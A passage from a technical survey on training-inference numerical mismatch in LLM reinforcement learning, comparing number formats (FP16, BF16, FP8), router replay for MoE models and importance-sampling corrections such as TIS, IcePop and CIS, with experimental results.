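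The mismatch may not have been the only thing that differed. Making the programs match usually means changing the trainer's kernels as well as the engine's. Unimatch, for example, has a slightly smaller average rounding error in the forward pass than the ordinary programs do. A cleaner test would keep the modified trainer and replace only the engine. This would bring back the mismatch without changing the trainer's arithmetic.

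Stable training also may not require removing the mismatch completely. Zhu and colleagues took the ordinary run at step 200, shortly before it collapsed, and continued it with router replay and several corrections to the loss. Between 27 and 56% of the ordinary run's mismatch remained, but the model did not collapse. It scored 35.8% on AIME 2024, close to the exact run's 36.7%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from automatically graded mathematics problems. For agents that use tools, the best evidence that the mismatch causes their failures is still the hardware change described in section 3, and several other explanations have not been ruled out.

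Experiments with an exact engine cannot show which mechanism destabilizes the reward, because the engine removes drift, the extreme gaps on improbable tokens, and the difference between the trained and deployed policies all at once. Separating their effects requires experiments that remove only part of the mismatch.

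## Can the gap be narrowed without exact equality?

Exact agreement between the engine and the trainer takes a lot of engineering, and most systems that achieve it support only a few models or types of GPU. Simpler measures reduce the numerical discrepancy without removing it. Developers can change the number format, compute the output layer more precisely, copy the engine's choice of experts into the trainer, or run the trainer in the engine's low-precision format.

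### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, proposed using FP16 in both programs. Like BF16, it has 16 bits, but it divides them differently between range and precision:

| | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 5 | 8 |
| Fraction bits | 10 | 7 |
| Smallest normal positive number | 0.00006 | about 10⁻³⁸ |
| Largest number | about 66,000 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
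| Next number above 1 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |

FP16 has eight times as many values as BF16 between one power of two and the next. It can store 257, for example, which BF16 rounds to 256. Two programs that add in different orders still round differently in FP16, but their rounding errors are about an eighth as large.

FP16's drawback is its smaller range, which mainly affects gradients. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ is too small for FP16 and becomes zero. Trainers prevent this with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a large number $S$. With $S$ = 65,536, the gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.00066, which FP16 can store. The trainer then divides by $S$ in a more precise format before it changes the weights. If a scaled gradient overflows, the trainer lowers $S$, and after a number of steps without overflow it raises $S$ again. All GPUs have to check for overflow before each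 update. BF16 became the standard largely because it avoids loss scaling and these checks. Qi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs the extra range less, because earlier training has settled the typical size of the model's weights and activations.

Compared with BF16, FP16 made the gap between the engine's and trainer's log-probabilities for whole answers about 24 times smaller. That figure is plausible because FP16's rounding errors are an eighth as large. This should shrink the random part of the gap about 8 times and the one-sided part, which grows with the square of the error, about 64 times, so the overall reduction should fall between the two. FP16 did not make the model itself noticeably better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

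To test the effect on training, the researchers collected 1,460 mathematics problems that this model solved in 20 to 80% of its attempts. A sound training method should eventually teach the model to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in the verl framework and 84% in Oat, another framework, and then collapsed. The only BF16 method that stayed stable, which used a correction in the loss, reached 95%. In FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. A basic policy-gradient method reached 99% on these problems and 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% on AIME 2024 for the stable BF16 run.

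The advantage also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter dense model, the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and a model derived from Llama. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the BF16 run collapsed after about 600 steps, but the FP16 run did not.

Qi and colleagues overstate the case when they call BF16's low precision the root cause of the mismatch and say that FP16 "virtually" eliminates it. Unimatch trained stably in BF16 once the two programs rounded identically, so low precision does harm only when the programs' errors differ. FP16 still rounds, and an FP16 run in *Beyond Precision* collapsed unless its learning rate was lowered over time. FP16's smaller range can also cause failures. In *QaRL*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried FP16 for the trainer's stored weights and got invalid gradients despite loss scaling, a problem they did not have with BF16. Qi and colleagues expect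 that very large models may need extra work to prevent overflow in FP16.

### A more precise trainer that failed to learn

If rounding causes the mismatch, running the trainer in FP32 might seem a safe choice. Dirhoussi and colleagues found that it can stop a model from learning at all. They were testing TRL, Hugging Face's training library, on a task in which the reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer. The best strategy is to end the answer immediately, and any working method should learn this within a few steps. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 100 steps with several combinations of formats:

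| Stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Engine | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

When both programs used BF16 arithmetic and the weights were stored in FP32, the average reward rose from −109 to −20. When only the trainer used FP32 arithmetic, the reward stayed around −100.

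The researchers traced the failure to clipping. The training loop used the engine's probability as the denominator of the policy ratio, so it treated any numerical gap as a change in the policy. If the FP32 trainer's log-probability for a token is 0.25 nats higher than the engine's, the ratio is $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$ before the weights have changed. With a clipping limit of 1.2, that token contributes nothing to the update if it is in a good answer. Dirhoussi and colleagues call this phantom clipping. By the third step, it had raised the share of clipped tokens to 13.5%, compared with 1.0% in the run with BF16 arithmetic in both programs.

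Several follow-up experiments support this explanation. The model learned when the researchers computed the ratio from a separate BF16 pass but kept the FP32 gradients, so the gradients were not the cause. It also learned when they raised the clipping limit so high that almost no token reached it, even though the numerical gap still affected the ratios.

The experiment reproduces a stall on a toy task, which differs from the late collapses in longer runs. Phantom clipping also cannot occur at the first update if the trainer itself recomputes the old probability.

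Matching the formats does not always work either. The fifth run in the table used BF16 throughout and still failed, because very small updates are lost when the trainer stores its weights in BF16. Dirhoussi and colleagues therefore recommend either using FP16 in both programs or doing the arithmetic in BF16 and storing the weights in FP32.

### When matching matters more than precision

A result from Qi and colleagues seems to contradict this, because a difference in formats between the trainer and the engine helped. Training became more stable when they kept the trainer in BF16 and made the engine more precise. With an FP32 engine the run did not collapse at all, though generation was nearly three times slower.

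The two results fit together if the programs' errors are sometimes similar and sometimes not. Let $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_q$ be the typical sizes of the trainer's and engine's errors compared with exact arithmetic, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors. If the errors average zero, the typical size of the mismatch is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_p\sigma_q}.$$

Suppose each program's error is 0.05 nats. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the mismatch between the programs is 0.071 nats, and making one program exact reduces it to 0.05. If their correlation is 0.9, most of the error cancels and the mismatch is 0.022 nats, so making one program exact more than doubles it, to 0.05. Higher precision in both programs reduces the mismatch in either case, so switching both to FP16 is safer than switching only the trainer to FP32.

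The correlation depends on where each program rounds. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) compares a program that rounds an intermediate result to BF16 with one that keeps it in FP32:

$$R\big(g(R(f(x)))\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R\big(g(f(x))\big),$$

where $R$ rounds to BF16 and $f$ and $g$ are two successive operations. If $f(x)$ is 257 and $g$ adds 1, the first program gets 256 and the second 258. The second is more accurate, but the two would agree if both rounded in the same places, whether or not that included the intermediate result.

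*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem when a model moves from one manufacturer's chips to another's. Using FP32 brought the outputs of one model, Jais, much closer to the reference. But the paper concludes from its tests as a whole that higher precision is not a safe default for matching a BF16 reference.

A gap remains even when the trainer and vLLM use the same number format. Dirhoussi and colleagues report a precision gap of exactly zero for BF16 arithmetic, but they measured it by comparing two BF16 passes within the trainer. Early in training, the trainer's BF16 log-probabilities differed from vLLM's by about 0.035 nats on average. Some of that difference may have come from weight updates made after vLLM generated the answers.

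### A 32-bit output layer

Developers can also raise the precision of only the output layer, which computes the logits. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit in that range can shift it by up to about 0.06. No later layer can reduce this error, so it directly affects the probabilities.

*MiniMax-M1*, a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, described the problem in June 2025, two months before the post by Yao and colleagues. While MiniMax was training the 456-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, a precision mismatch between the training and inference kernels kept the reward from growing. MiniMax reduced the mismatch by computing the output layer in FP32, and could then train the model at full scale.

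*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, included the same fix in a training recipe called ScaleRL. The study looks at how the reward grows with the amount of compute $C$. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, it fits each run to the curve

$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the level at which the reward would flatten out, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ measures how efficiently the run uses compute. These parameters separate changes that make learning faster from those that raise the level the reward can reach. Across three runs of the full recipe, the margin of error on $A$ was about 0.02. On Llama-4 Scout, a large MoE, ScaleRL did better with the FP32 output layer than without it.

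An FP32 output layer cannot correct errors that have built up in earlier layers, so if the two programs pass it different inputs, it will still compute different logits. Qi and colleagues note that both the ByteDance team and Yao and colleagues found that this fix was not enough to prevent a collapse. Both programs also have to use the fix, or it may create a new difference in rounding.

### Replaying the router's choices

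Router replay, described in section 2, is also a practical remedy for MoE models. The engine records the experts it chose for every token in every layer, and the trainer must use the same ones. Ma and colleagues call their version R3, for Rollout Routing Replay.

The trainer still computes its own router scores, $s_i$. Let $I_i$ be 1 if the engine chose expert $i$ and 0 if it did not. The layer's output is then

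$$y=\sum_i g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}},$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Only the choice of experts comes from the engine, while the trainer computes their weights.

Suppose the router picks two of three experts. In the engine, their scores are 2.0, 1.3001 and 1.3000, so it picks the first two. In the trainer, they are 2.0, 1.2999 and 1.3000, so without replay the trainer would pick the first and third. With replay, it uses the first two and weights them 0.67 and 0.33 based on its own scores.

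Gradients still reach the router because the weights $g_i$ depend on the trainer's scores. If the second expert's output would have made a good answer more likely, the update raises that expert's score relative to the first. The third expert gets no gradient from this token, which is correct because the rollout did not use it. Replaying the engine's weights as well would have blocked the router's gradients and left it untrained.

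Replay halved the KL divergence between the programs, and about a tenth as many tokens had probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that the average log-probability gap fell by about 38%. This is similar to halving the KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the gap.

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics for up to 180 steps, with 2,048 answers per step. The table shows the best average score on four benchmarks during each run:

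| Starting model and updates per batch | GRPO | Collapse at step | GRPO with replay | Collapse at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 updates | 48.8 | 120 | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned, 1 update | 62.2 | 60 | 71.8 | None |
| Base, 1 update | 61.7 | 105 | 70.7 | None |

In the second comparison, more than 10% of tokens differed by over a factor of two after step 60 without replay, while the share stayed below 0.01% with replay. Adding a correction to the loss on top of replay brought no clear benefit and lowered the score in this comparison to 70.1.

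Replay also helped an agent that worked on software problems over several turns. The training run stayed stable and reached 38.6% on SWE-bench Verified with replay, but collapsed at about step 90 and reached 31.8% without it. This comparison is a more controlled test for tool-using agents than the GPU change in section 3, although it applies only to MoE models.

The scores in the table somewhat exaggerate the gain, because each is the best of many checkpoints and a run that collapses early leaves fewer to choose from. The difference in stability is stronger evidence of a benefit. But in the tests reported in *Relax*, the reward followed the same curve with and without replay, so a smaller mismatch does not always bring a visible improvement.

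Replay adds fairly little overhead. Ma and colleagues measured a 3.45% increase in time per token and a few extra gigabytes of ordinary memory on each machine. An engine can store the recorded choices along with the KV cache, so an agent does not have to process its earlier turns again. The overhead depends on the software, however. Replay lengthened a training step by 32% in verl but by only 1.9% in *Relax*, which transfers the recorded choices while other work is under way.

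Routing replay doesn't remove ordinary rounding differences, so a gap about as large as a dense model's remains. With several updates per batch, it also makes newer weights use experts that an older version of the router chose. The Qwen team has compared this method with replaying the trainer's own earlier choices, which has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

### Why 8-bit engines are attractive

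FP16 and BF16 use the same amount of memory and run at the same speed, but an 8-bit engine can be much faster. It reads half as many bytes for each weight, and the GPU's matrix units can in theory do twice as many operations per second. The saved memory also leaves room for a larger KV cache.

The usual 8-bit format for this purpose, E4M3, has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and its largest value is 448. The engine divides the weights into blocks of 128 by 128 and gives each block its own scale. If the largest weight in a block is 0.448, the scale is 0.001. Dividing a weight of 0.1234 by that scale gives 123.4, which rounds to 120, so the engine uses 0.120, an error of nearly 3%. Because the weights change at every training step, the engine needs newly rounded copies each time.

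*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the speedup from FP8 in verl. With FP8 in the main matrix multiplications, generation was 10 to 20% faster for the dense Qwen3-8B-Base and 30 to 50% faster for the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. For the 8B model, an FP8 KV cache alone made generation 38% faster, and combining it with FP8 matrix multiplications made it 44% faster. The cache helped this much because answers were up to 20,000 tokens long, and the BF16 engine often ran out of memory and had to interrupt requests.

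*Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested an FP8 engine with a BF16 trainer. This setup worked well with answers of up to 4,000 tokens, but it fell behind at 8,000, and at 16,000 its accuracy collapsed after only 20 steps. It also worked well when the model already knew how to solve the problems, but not when an untuned base model had to learn. The researchers suggest that a confident model is less sensitive to small errors, which is consistent with the effect of rounding on log-probabilities described in section 2.

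Qiu and colleagues used a simple correction in the loss, and several of their runs closely followed the BF16 results. These are the stable FP8 runs that Marek and Ryabinin contrasted with Microsoft's. But another run in the same paper, on the MoE, failed. The mismatch grew slowly until about step 700, when the KL divergence jumped above 5 and accuracy dropped sharply. The delay is consistent with slowly accumulating drift, though it does not rule out other causes.

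### Training in the engine's own format

A trainer can avoid most of this mismatch by rounding in the same way as the engine. The trainer's forward pass uses the same 8-bit weights and activations as the engine, while a more precise master copy of the weights accumulates the small updates. In the example above, both programs would compute with 0.120, and the trainer would apply its updates to 0.1234. Because the trainer makes the same rounding error as the engine, that error can no longer bias the trainer's updates in one direction for hundreds of steps.

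Jet-RL does this for all the large matrix multiplications. Its average benchmark scores were:

| Model, problems and maximum answer length | BF16 in both | FP8 engine, BF16 trainer | FP8 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, 8K | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8K | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 8K | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16K | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 16K | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
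| Qwen3-8B-Base, harder problems, 16K | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

Matching the formats helped in every case. According to the paper, the loss compared with BF16 is usually below 1%, but it was between 0.9 and 3.0 points in five of the six cases. The length-based explanation is also incomplete, because Qwen2.5-7B failed with the mixed formats at 8,000 tokens but learned at 16,000.

Jet-RL made generation 7 to 33% faster, with the smallest gains when the engine split the model over more GPUs. FP8 also made the trainer 1.41 times as fast for the 8B model. A whole training step was 1.16 times as fast.

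Qiu and colleagues used FP8 in both programs to train the MoE that had failed with mixed formats. This run did not collapse and ended with about the same accuracy as the BF16 run. The mismatch was smaller than when only the engine used FP8, but larger than with BF16, because the two programs still used different kernels. They saw no significant speedup in the trainer.

Rounding gradients to 8 bits takes more care than rounding weights. When Qiu and colleagues used E4M3 for the backward pass too, training collapsed after about 500 steps. In one type of expert layer, an average of 5% of gradient blocks contained values outside E4M3's range. E5M2, an 8-bit format with more range and less precision, avoided the collapse. Qiu and colleagues also kept the router in BF16, because rounding it to 8 bits in the engine had increased the mismatch. Raising the router to FP32 brought little further benefit.

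QaRL goes down to four bits for the weights and keeps the activations at 16. Many systems only imitate low-precision weights during training. *QATFactory* (2026), for example, simulates the engine's rounding but does the surrounding arithmetic in BF16. Gu and colleagues instead run the trainer's forward pass with low-bit matrix multiplications, then send the same rounded weights to the engine. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which would keep gradients from reaching the master weights. In the backward pass, they therefore treat the derivative as 1, a standard trick known as the straight-through estimator.

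On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the average mathematics score was 52.1 with BF16, 45.7 with a 4-bit engine and an ordinary trainer, and 51.2 with QaRL. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were 51.8, 43.9 and 48.9, in the same order. With QaRL, a training step for the 30B model was 1.3 times as fast as with BF16, compared with 1.4 times for the 4-bit engine with an ordinary trainer.

Some of this improvement comes from QaRL's new loss rather than from matching the arithmetic. Low-bit engines sometimes produce repetitive or garbled text in long answers, and the new loss limits how much these answers affect training. When Gu and colleagues kept the matching trainer but used an existing loss, training was unstable and eventually collapsed. They expected bitwise agreement to make the system about half as fast, so they chose not to pursue it. They rely instead on a correction in the loss for the remaining mismatch.

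## Can the loss be reweighted to correct for the mismatch?

Some mismatch remains even with closer number formats and router replay, so many training systems also correct for it in the loss. They multiply each token's contribution to the update by a weight that compensates for the engine sampling that token too often or too rarely. Exact weights make the update correct on average, but a few can be enormous, and the main methods differ in how they limit them.

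### A token that counts a hundred times

Suppose the trainer needs the average of some quantity $f$ over tokens drawn from its own distribution $p$, but its tokens come from the engine's distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q_v$ solves the problem:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{p}[f] &= \sum_v p_v f_v = \sum_v q_v\,\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,f_v\\ &= \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac{p}{q}\,f\Big].\end{aligned}$$

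Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling. The weight is the mismatch ratio, $k = p/q$. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.52 and the engine gives it 0.50, its term in the loss is multiplied by 1.04. Exact weights also cancel the drift described in section 3, because the mean score becomes $\sum_v q_v (p_v/q_v) s_v = \sum_v p_v s_v$, which is always zero.

The trainer has to treat the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, because the weight only corrects for where the sample came from. As Li explains, differentiating the weight too would add a term to the update that is unrelated to improving the reward.

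If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the engine gives it 0.0001, the token's weight is 100. The engine samples it once in 10,000 visits to this prefix, a hundred times too rarely, and the weight corrects for this exactly. But most batches will not contain the token, and in a batch that does, it counts as much as 100 ordinary tokens. If the programs otherwise agree, this token produces nearly all the variance of the weights at that position, which is about 0.98.

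The documentation of swift, a training framework, describes a way to express this loss of information, called the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]},$$

where $w$ is the weight. It is 1 when all weights are equal. In this example it is about 0.5, so the weighted samples are worth about half as many unweighted ones.

Weights below 1 don't cause this problem. If the two probabilities were swapped, the token would have a weight of 0.01, and at worst a sample would count for almost nothing.

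### Truncating, masking and rejecting

Yao and colleagues limit the weight with truncated importance sampling (TIS), an established statistical technique. They replace $k_t$ with $\min(k_t, C)$ for a fixed cap $C$. In PPO and GRPO, this weight multiplies the usual clipped loss:

$$-\min(k_t, C)\;\min\big(r_t A,\;\text{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The policy ratio $r_t$ here uses the trainer's recomputed old probability, so clipping responds only to changes in the weights. If the ratio has the engine's probability in its denominator instead, verl leaves out $k_t$, because applying it would correct for the mismatch twice.

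IcePop, which the Ling Team used to train the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, sets a token's weight to zero when its ratio falls outside the interval from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. Sequence-level methods, which Liu, Li and colleagues proposed at ByteDance, give every token in an answer the same weight, based on the product of the ratios over the whole answer, $W=\prod_t k_t$. Seq-TIS caps that weight, while Seq-MIS rejects the answer when $W$ exceeds the cap.

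The table shows what each method does to the token with ratio 100 when $C = \beta = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the programs agree on every other token in the answer.

| Method | Weight | This token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact token ratio | $k_t$ | 100 | 1 |
| TIS | $\min(k_t, C)$ | 2 | 1 |
| IcePop | $k_t$ if $\alpha \le k_t \le \beta$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
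| Seq-TIS | $\min(W, C)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Seq-MIS | $W$ if $W \le C$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

For this extreme token, TIS corrects almost nothing. On average the token should contribute 0.01 times its gradient, but it contributes 0.0002 with TIS, 0.0001 without any correction and nothing with IcePop. TIS and IcePop help with tokens that have moderate ratios, such as 1.04, because these receive exactly the right weight. Both methods keep every weight at or below 2, which introduces the bias on extreme tokens. IcePop also adds a small bias at low ratios, since a token with a ratio of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.

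Whether to cap or discard depends on what caused the extreme ratio. If the engine and the trainer really do assign such different probabilities, the token carries useful information and capping preserves some of it. If the ratio comes from a faulty kernel or garbled text, even a weight of 2 is too high. Li recommends capping when the data are clean and the mismatch is moderate, and discarding when the answers with the largest weights are likely to be garbage.

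Rejection discards far more data than token-level weighting, because a single token can cause an answer of several thousand tokens to be thrown out. But token-level weights do not correct for the prefix (section 3). If the engine samples a token that the trainer would almost never choose, a token-level weight reduces the influence of that token alone, while a sequence weight reduces the influence of the entire answer.

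### The trouble with long answers

The table assumes that the programs agree on every token but one, which is unrealistic for long answers. With an average gap of 0.001 nats, the ratios in a typical 8,000-token answer multiply to about 1/3,000 (see section 3). Adding the token with ratio 100 raises the product to only about 1/30. Seq-TIS and Seq-MIS would both leave that weight unchanged, so the whole answer would have almost no effect on training.

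Some configurations also set a lower limit, accepting only answers whose product is between, for example, 0.5 and 2. If the logarithm of the product is roughly normally distributed, about a third of 800-token answers would pass at this average gap, but only 2% of 8,000-token answers. The model would then learn mostly from short answers. Li calls this the length trap and warns that it can teach a reasoning model to stop thinking early.

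verl therefore offers filters that average over the answer. One uses the geometric mean of the ratios, $W^{1/T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, and typically accepts values from 0.999 to 1.001. Another averages $k_t - 1 - \log k_t$, the $K_3$ estimate of the KL divergence from section 6, and typically rejects answers above a limit between 0.001 and 0.01.

These filters respond differently to tokens with extreme ratios. In an answer of 8,000 tokens, one token with a ratio of 100 changes the geometric mean by a factor of only 1.0006, which is well within the limits. The same token adds 0.012 to the $K_3$ average, which is enough to exceed the loosest typical limit. Li suggests combining either filter with token-level truncation.

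The usual limits do not suit every model. Ma and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.0015 nats per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which corresponds to a geometric mean ratio of about 0.9985. The usual limits would reject a typical answer from that model.

### How well truncation works in practice

Yao and colleagues tried TIS after fixes to vLLM, including an FP32 output layer, had narrowed the gap but not closed it. TIS improved the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where some of the gaps were extreme. In a similar run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the gaps were small, TIS did not always help, but it did not make training worse.

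They also compared TIS with three alternatives by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO on school mathematics problems. Only TIS worked consistently:

- Recomputing the old probabilities in the trainer, without a correction, could make the model's choices lose their randomness.
- Using the engine's probability in the policy ratio caused the phantom clipping described in section 7.
- Using the exact ratio without a cap amplified the noise in the gradient and made training unstable.

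Eight-bit engines are a harder test of the correction because they increase the mismatch. With an INT8 engine, the largest difference in token probability in the small model's runs rose from about 0.4 to about 1. In a companion post about quantized rollouts, Liu, Yao and colleagues reported that FP8 and INT8 engines did significantly worse than a BF16 engine when the loss had no correction. With TIS, the 32-billion-parameter model performed as well when trained on INT8 rollouts as on BF16 rollouts, and better than when trained on BF16 rollouts without TIS.

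An INT8 engine needs calibration to find suitable scales for its numbers, and this calibration is too slow to repeat after every update. Yao and colleagues calibrated once at the start and reused the result, because reinforcement learning changes a model's weights less than supervised fine-tuning does.

In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the MoE model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking on physics problems. Training collapsed without a correction. TIS only delayed the collapse, but Seq-MIS stabilized the run. Their version of Seq-MIS rejects answers by the geometric mean of the ratios, so the limit doesn't depend on answer length. Answers in their final training runs could reach 80,000 tokens, and the trainer made eight updates from each batch, so staleness may have contributed to the failure of TIS.

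### Why token weights can stand in for a sequence weight

The reward belongs to the whole answer, so in principle the correction should use the ratio for the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues explain when separate token weights are an acceptable substitute. Let $w_t$ be the trainer's current probability for a token divided by the engine's probability when it sampled the token, which equals the mismatch ratio times the policy ratio. The gradient of the average reward is

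$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\Big(\prod_{j} w_j\Big)\,R\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_t\Big],$$

where $p_t$ is now the trainer's current probability for token $t$. The usual token-level update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t\Big].$$

The two are equal when every $w_t$ is 1 and nearly equal close to that point, so the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the true one. In an answer of two tokens with ratios 1.001 and 1.002, the correct weight for both tokens is 1.003, and the token weights are off by at most 0.2%. If the ratios are 1.1 and 1.2, the correct weight is 1.32, and the token weights are much too small.

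Since $w_t$ is a product, it stays near 1 only if both the numerical discrepancy and the staleness are small. Zheng and colleagues use this condition to explain why several familiar techniques work. The importance weight is part of the approximation, clipping limits staleness, and replaying the choice of experts can reduce both sources of error. Dividing the loss by the length of the answer, as GRPO does, makes the approximation invalid.

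The condition is stricter than it looks, because the per-token ratios multiply over the whole answer. Li and colleagues measured a total gap of 8.9 nats on long answers from an FP8 engine, which puts the product far from 1 even though most individual ratios are close to 1. Token weights can still work in such cases. They correct the choice of each token, but the trainer still learns from the engine's prefixes and continuations. That should do little damage as long as the engine's answers are about as good as the trainer's would be.

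#### The experiments on a 30B model

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They paired an FP8 engine with a BF16 trainer to make the discrepancy large, and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Each update used 16 answers for each of 64 mathematics problems. Their baseline, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with the group's average reward subtracted, a clipping rule, and token weights capped at 5.

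With one update per batch, MiniRL was the most stable method and scored highest on 90 competition problems. Dividing by answer length kept training stable but lowered the score. When the importance weight was removed, the run quickly collapsed and the randomness of the model's choices dropped sharply. Because each batch was used only once, the weight corrected only the numerical discrepancy.

Replaying the engine's expert choices in the trainer reduced the KL divergence but did not improve the score, and runs with replay but no importance weight still failed quickly. This contradicts the large gains that Ma and colleagues reported for replay with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Ma's runs were too short, at no more than 180 steps, and too easy a test because the engine used BF16. They also point out that replay has a drawback, because it trains a version of the model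 that uses experts its own router would not have picked.

With two, four or eight updates per batch, the model needed both clipping and some form of replay to stay stable. Replaying the trainer's earlier choices worked better than replaying the engine's with two updates, but worse with four or eight, where those runs eventually became unstable. All the stable methods reached similar peak scores. Three versions of a smaller model, each started from different fine-tuning data, also reached similar peak scores.

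### A cap that depends on confidence

A fixed cap sets the same limit on the ratio for every token, although a ratio of 2 is a much larger disagreement for some tokens than for others. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cap that accounts for this difference, called calibrated importance sampling (CIS).

They measure the disagreement by the gap in log-odds,

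$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Taking the exponential and multiplying by $1-p$ gives $(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon} = p(1-q)/q = k - p$, and therefore

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The ratio thus depends on both the disagreement, $\varepsilon$, and the trainer's confidence in the token, $p$. If the odds differ by a factor of 3, the ratio is 2.98 for a token with probability 0.01 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99.

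CIS limits the disagreement instead of the ratio. It caps $e^\varepsilon$ at $1+\lambda$ for every token, which is the same as using the weight

$$\min\{k,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\}.$$

With the default $\lambda = 2.3$, truncation starts when the odds differ by a factor of 3.3, whatever the token's probability. A fixed cap of 2 starts at very different points:

| Trainer's probability | Cap on the ratio with CIS | Odds factor at which CIS truncates | Odds factor at which a fixed cap of 2 truncates |
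|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 3.3 | 101 |

The fixed cap truncates fairly ordinary mismatches on unlikely tokens but leaves huge ones on likely tokens unchanged, so most of its bias falls on positions where the model is uncertain. CIS gives the token with ratio 100 a weight of 3.28 instead of 2. For tokens with a probability below 0.3, CIS had less than half the bias of TIS.

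A common limit makes sense only if the log-odds gap is about the same size at every level of confidence. To check this, Yu and colleagues grouped about 12 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B by the trainer's confidence and compared the typical gap in each group. Where CIS acts, the typical log-odds gap varied by a factor of 1.3 between groups, while the typical log ratio varied by a factor of 115.

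The same measurements show why a cap matters more for MoE models. The log-odds gap exceeded 1 for 1.13% of tokens in the MoE but only 0.028% in a dense model, and the largest gap was 19.4 in the MoE and 2.1 in the dense model. In the MoE after training, tokens with ratios above 1 produced 99.96% of the variance in the ratio, which is why CIS has no lower limit.

#### Results on three MoE models

Yu and colleagues trained three MoE models on GSM8K with three random seeds each. The table gives their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

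| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Seq-TIS | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Seq-MIS | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was often about as large. (For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best alternative was GSPO, a sequence-level algorithm not in the table, which scored 69.2.) The other methods ranked differently from model to model.

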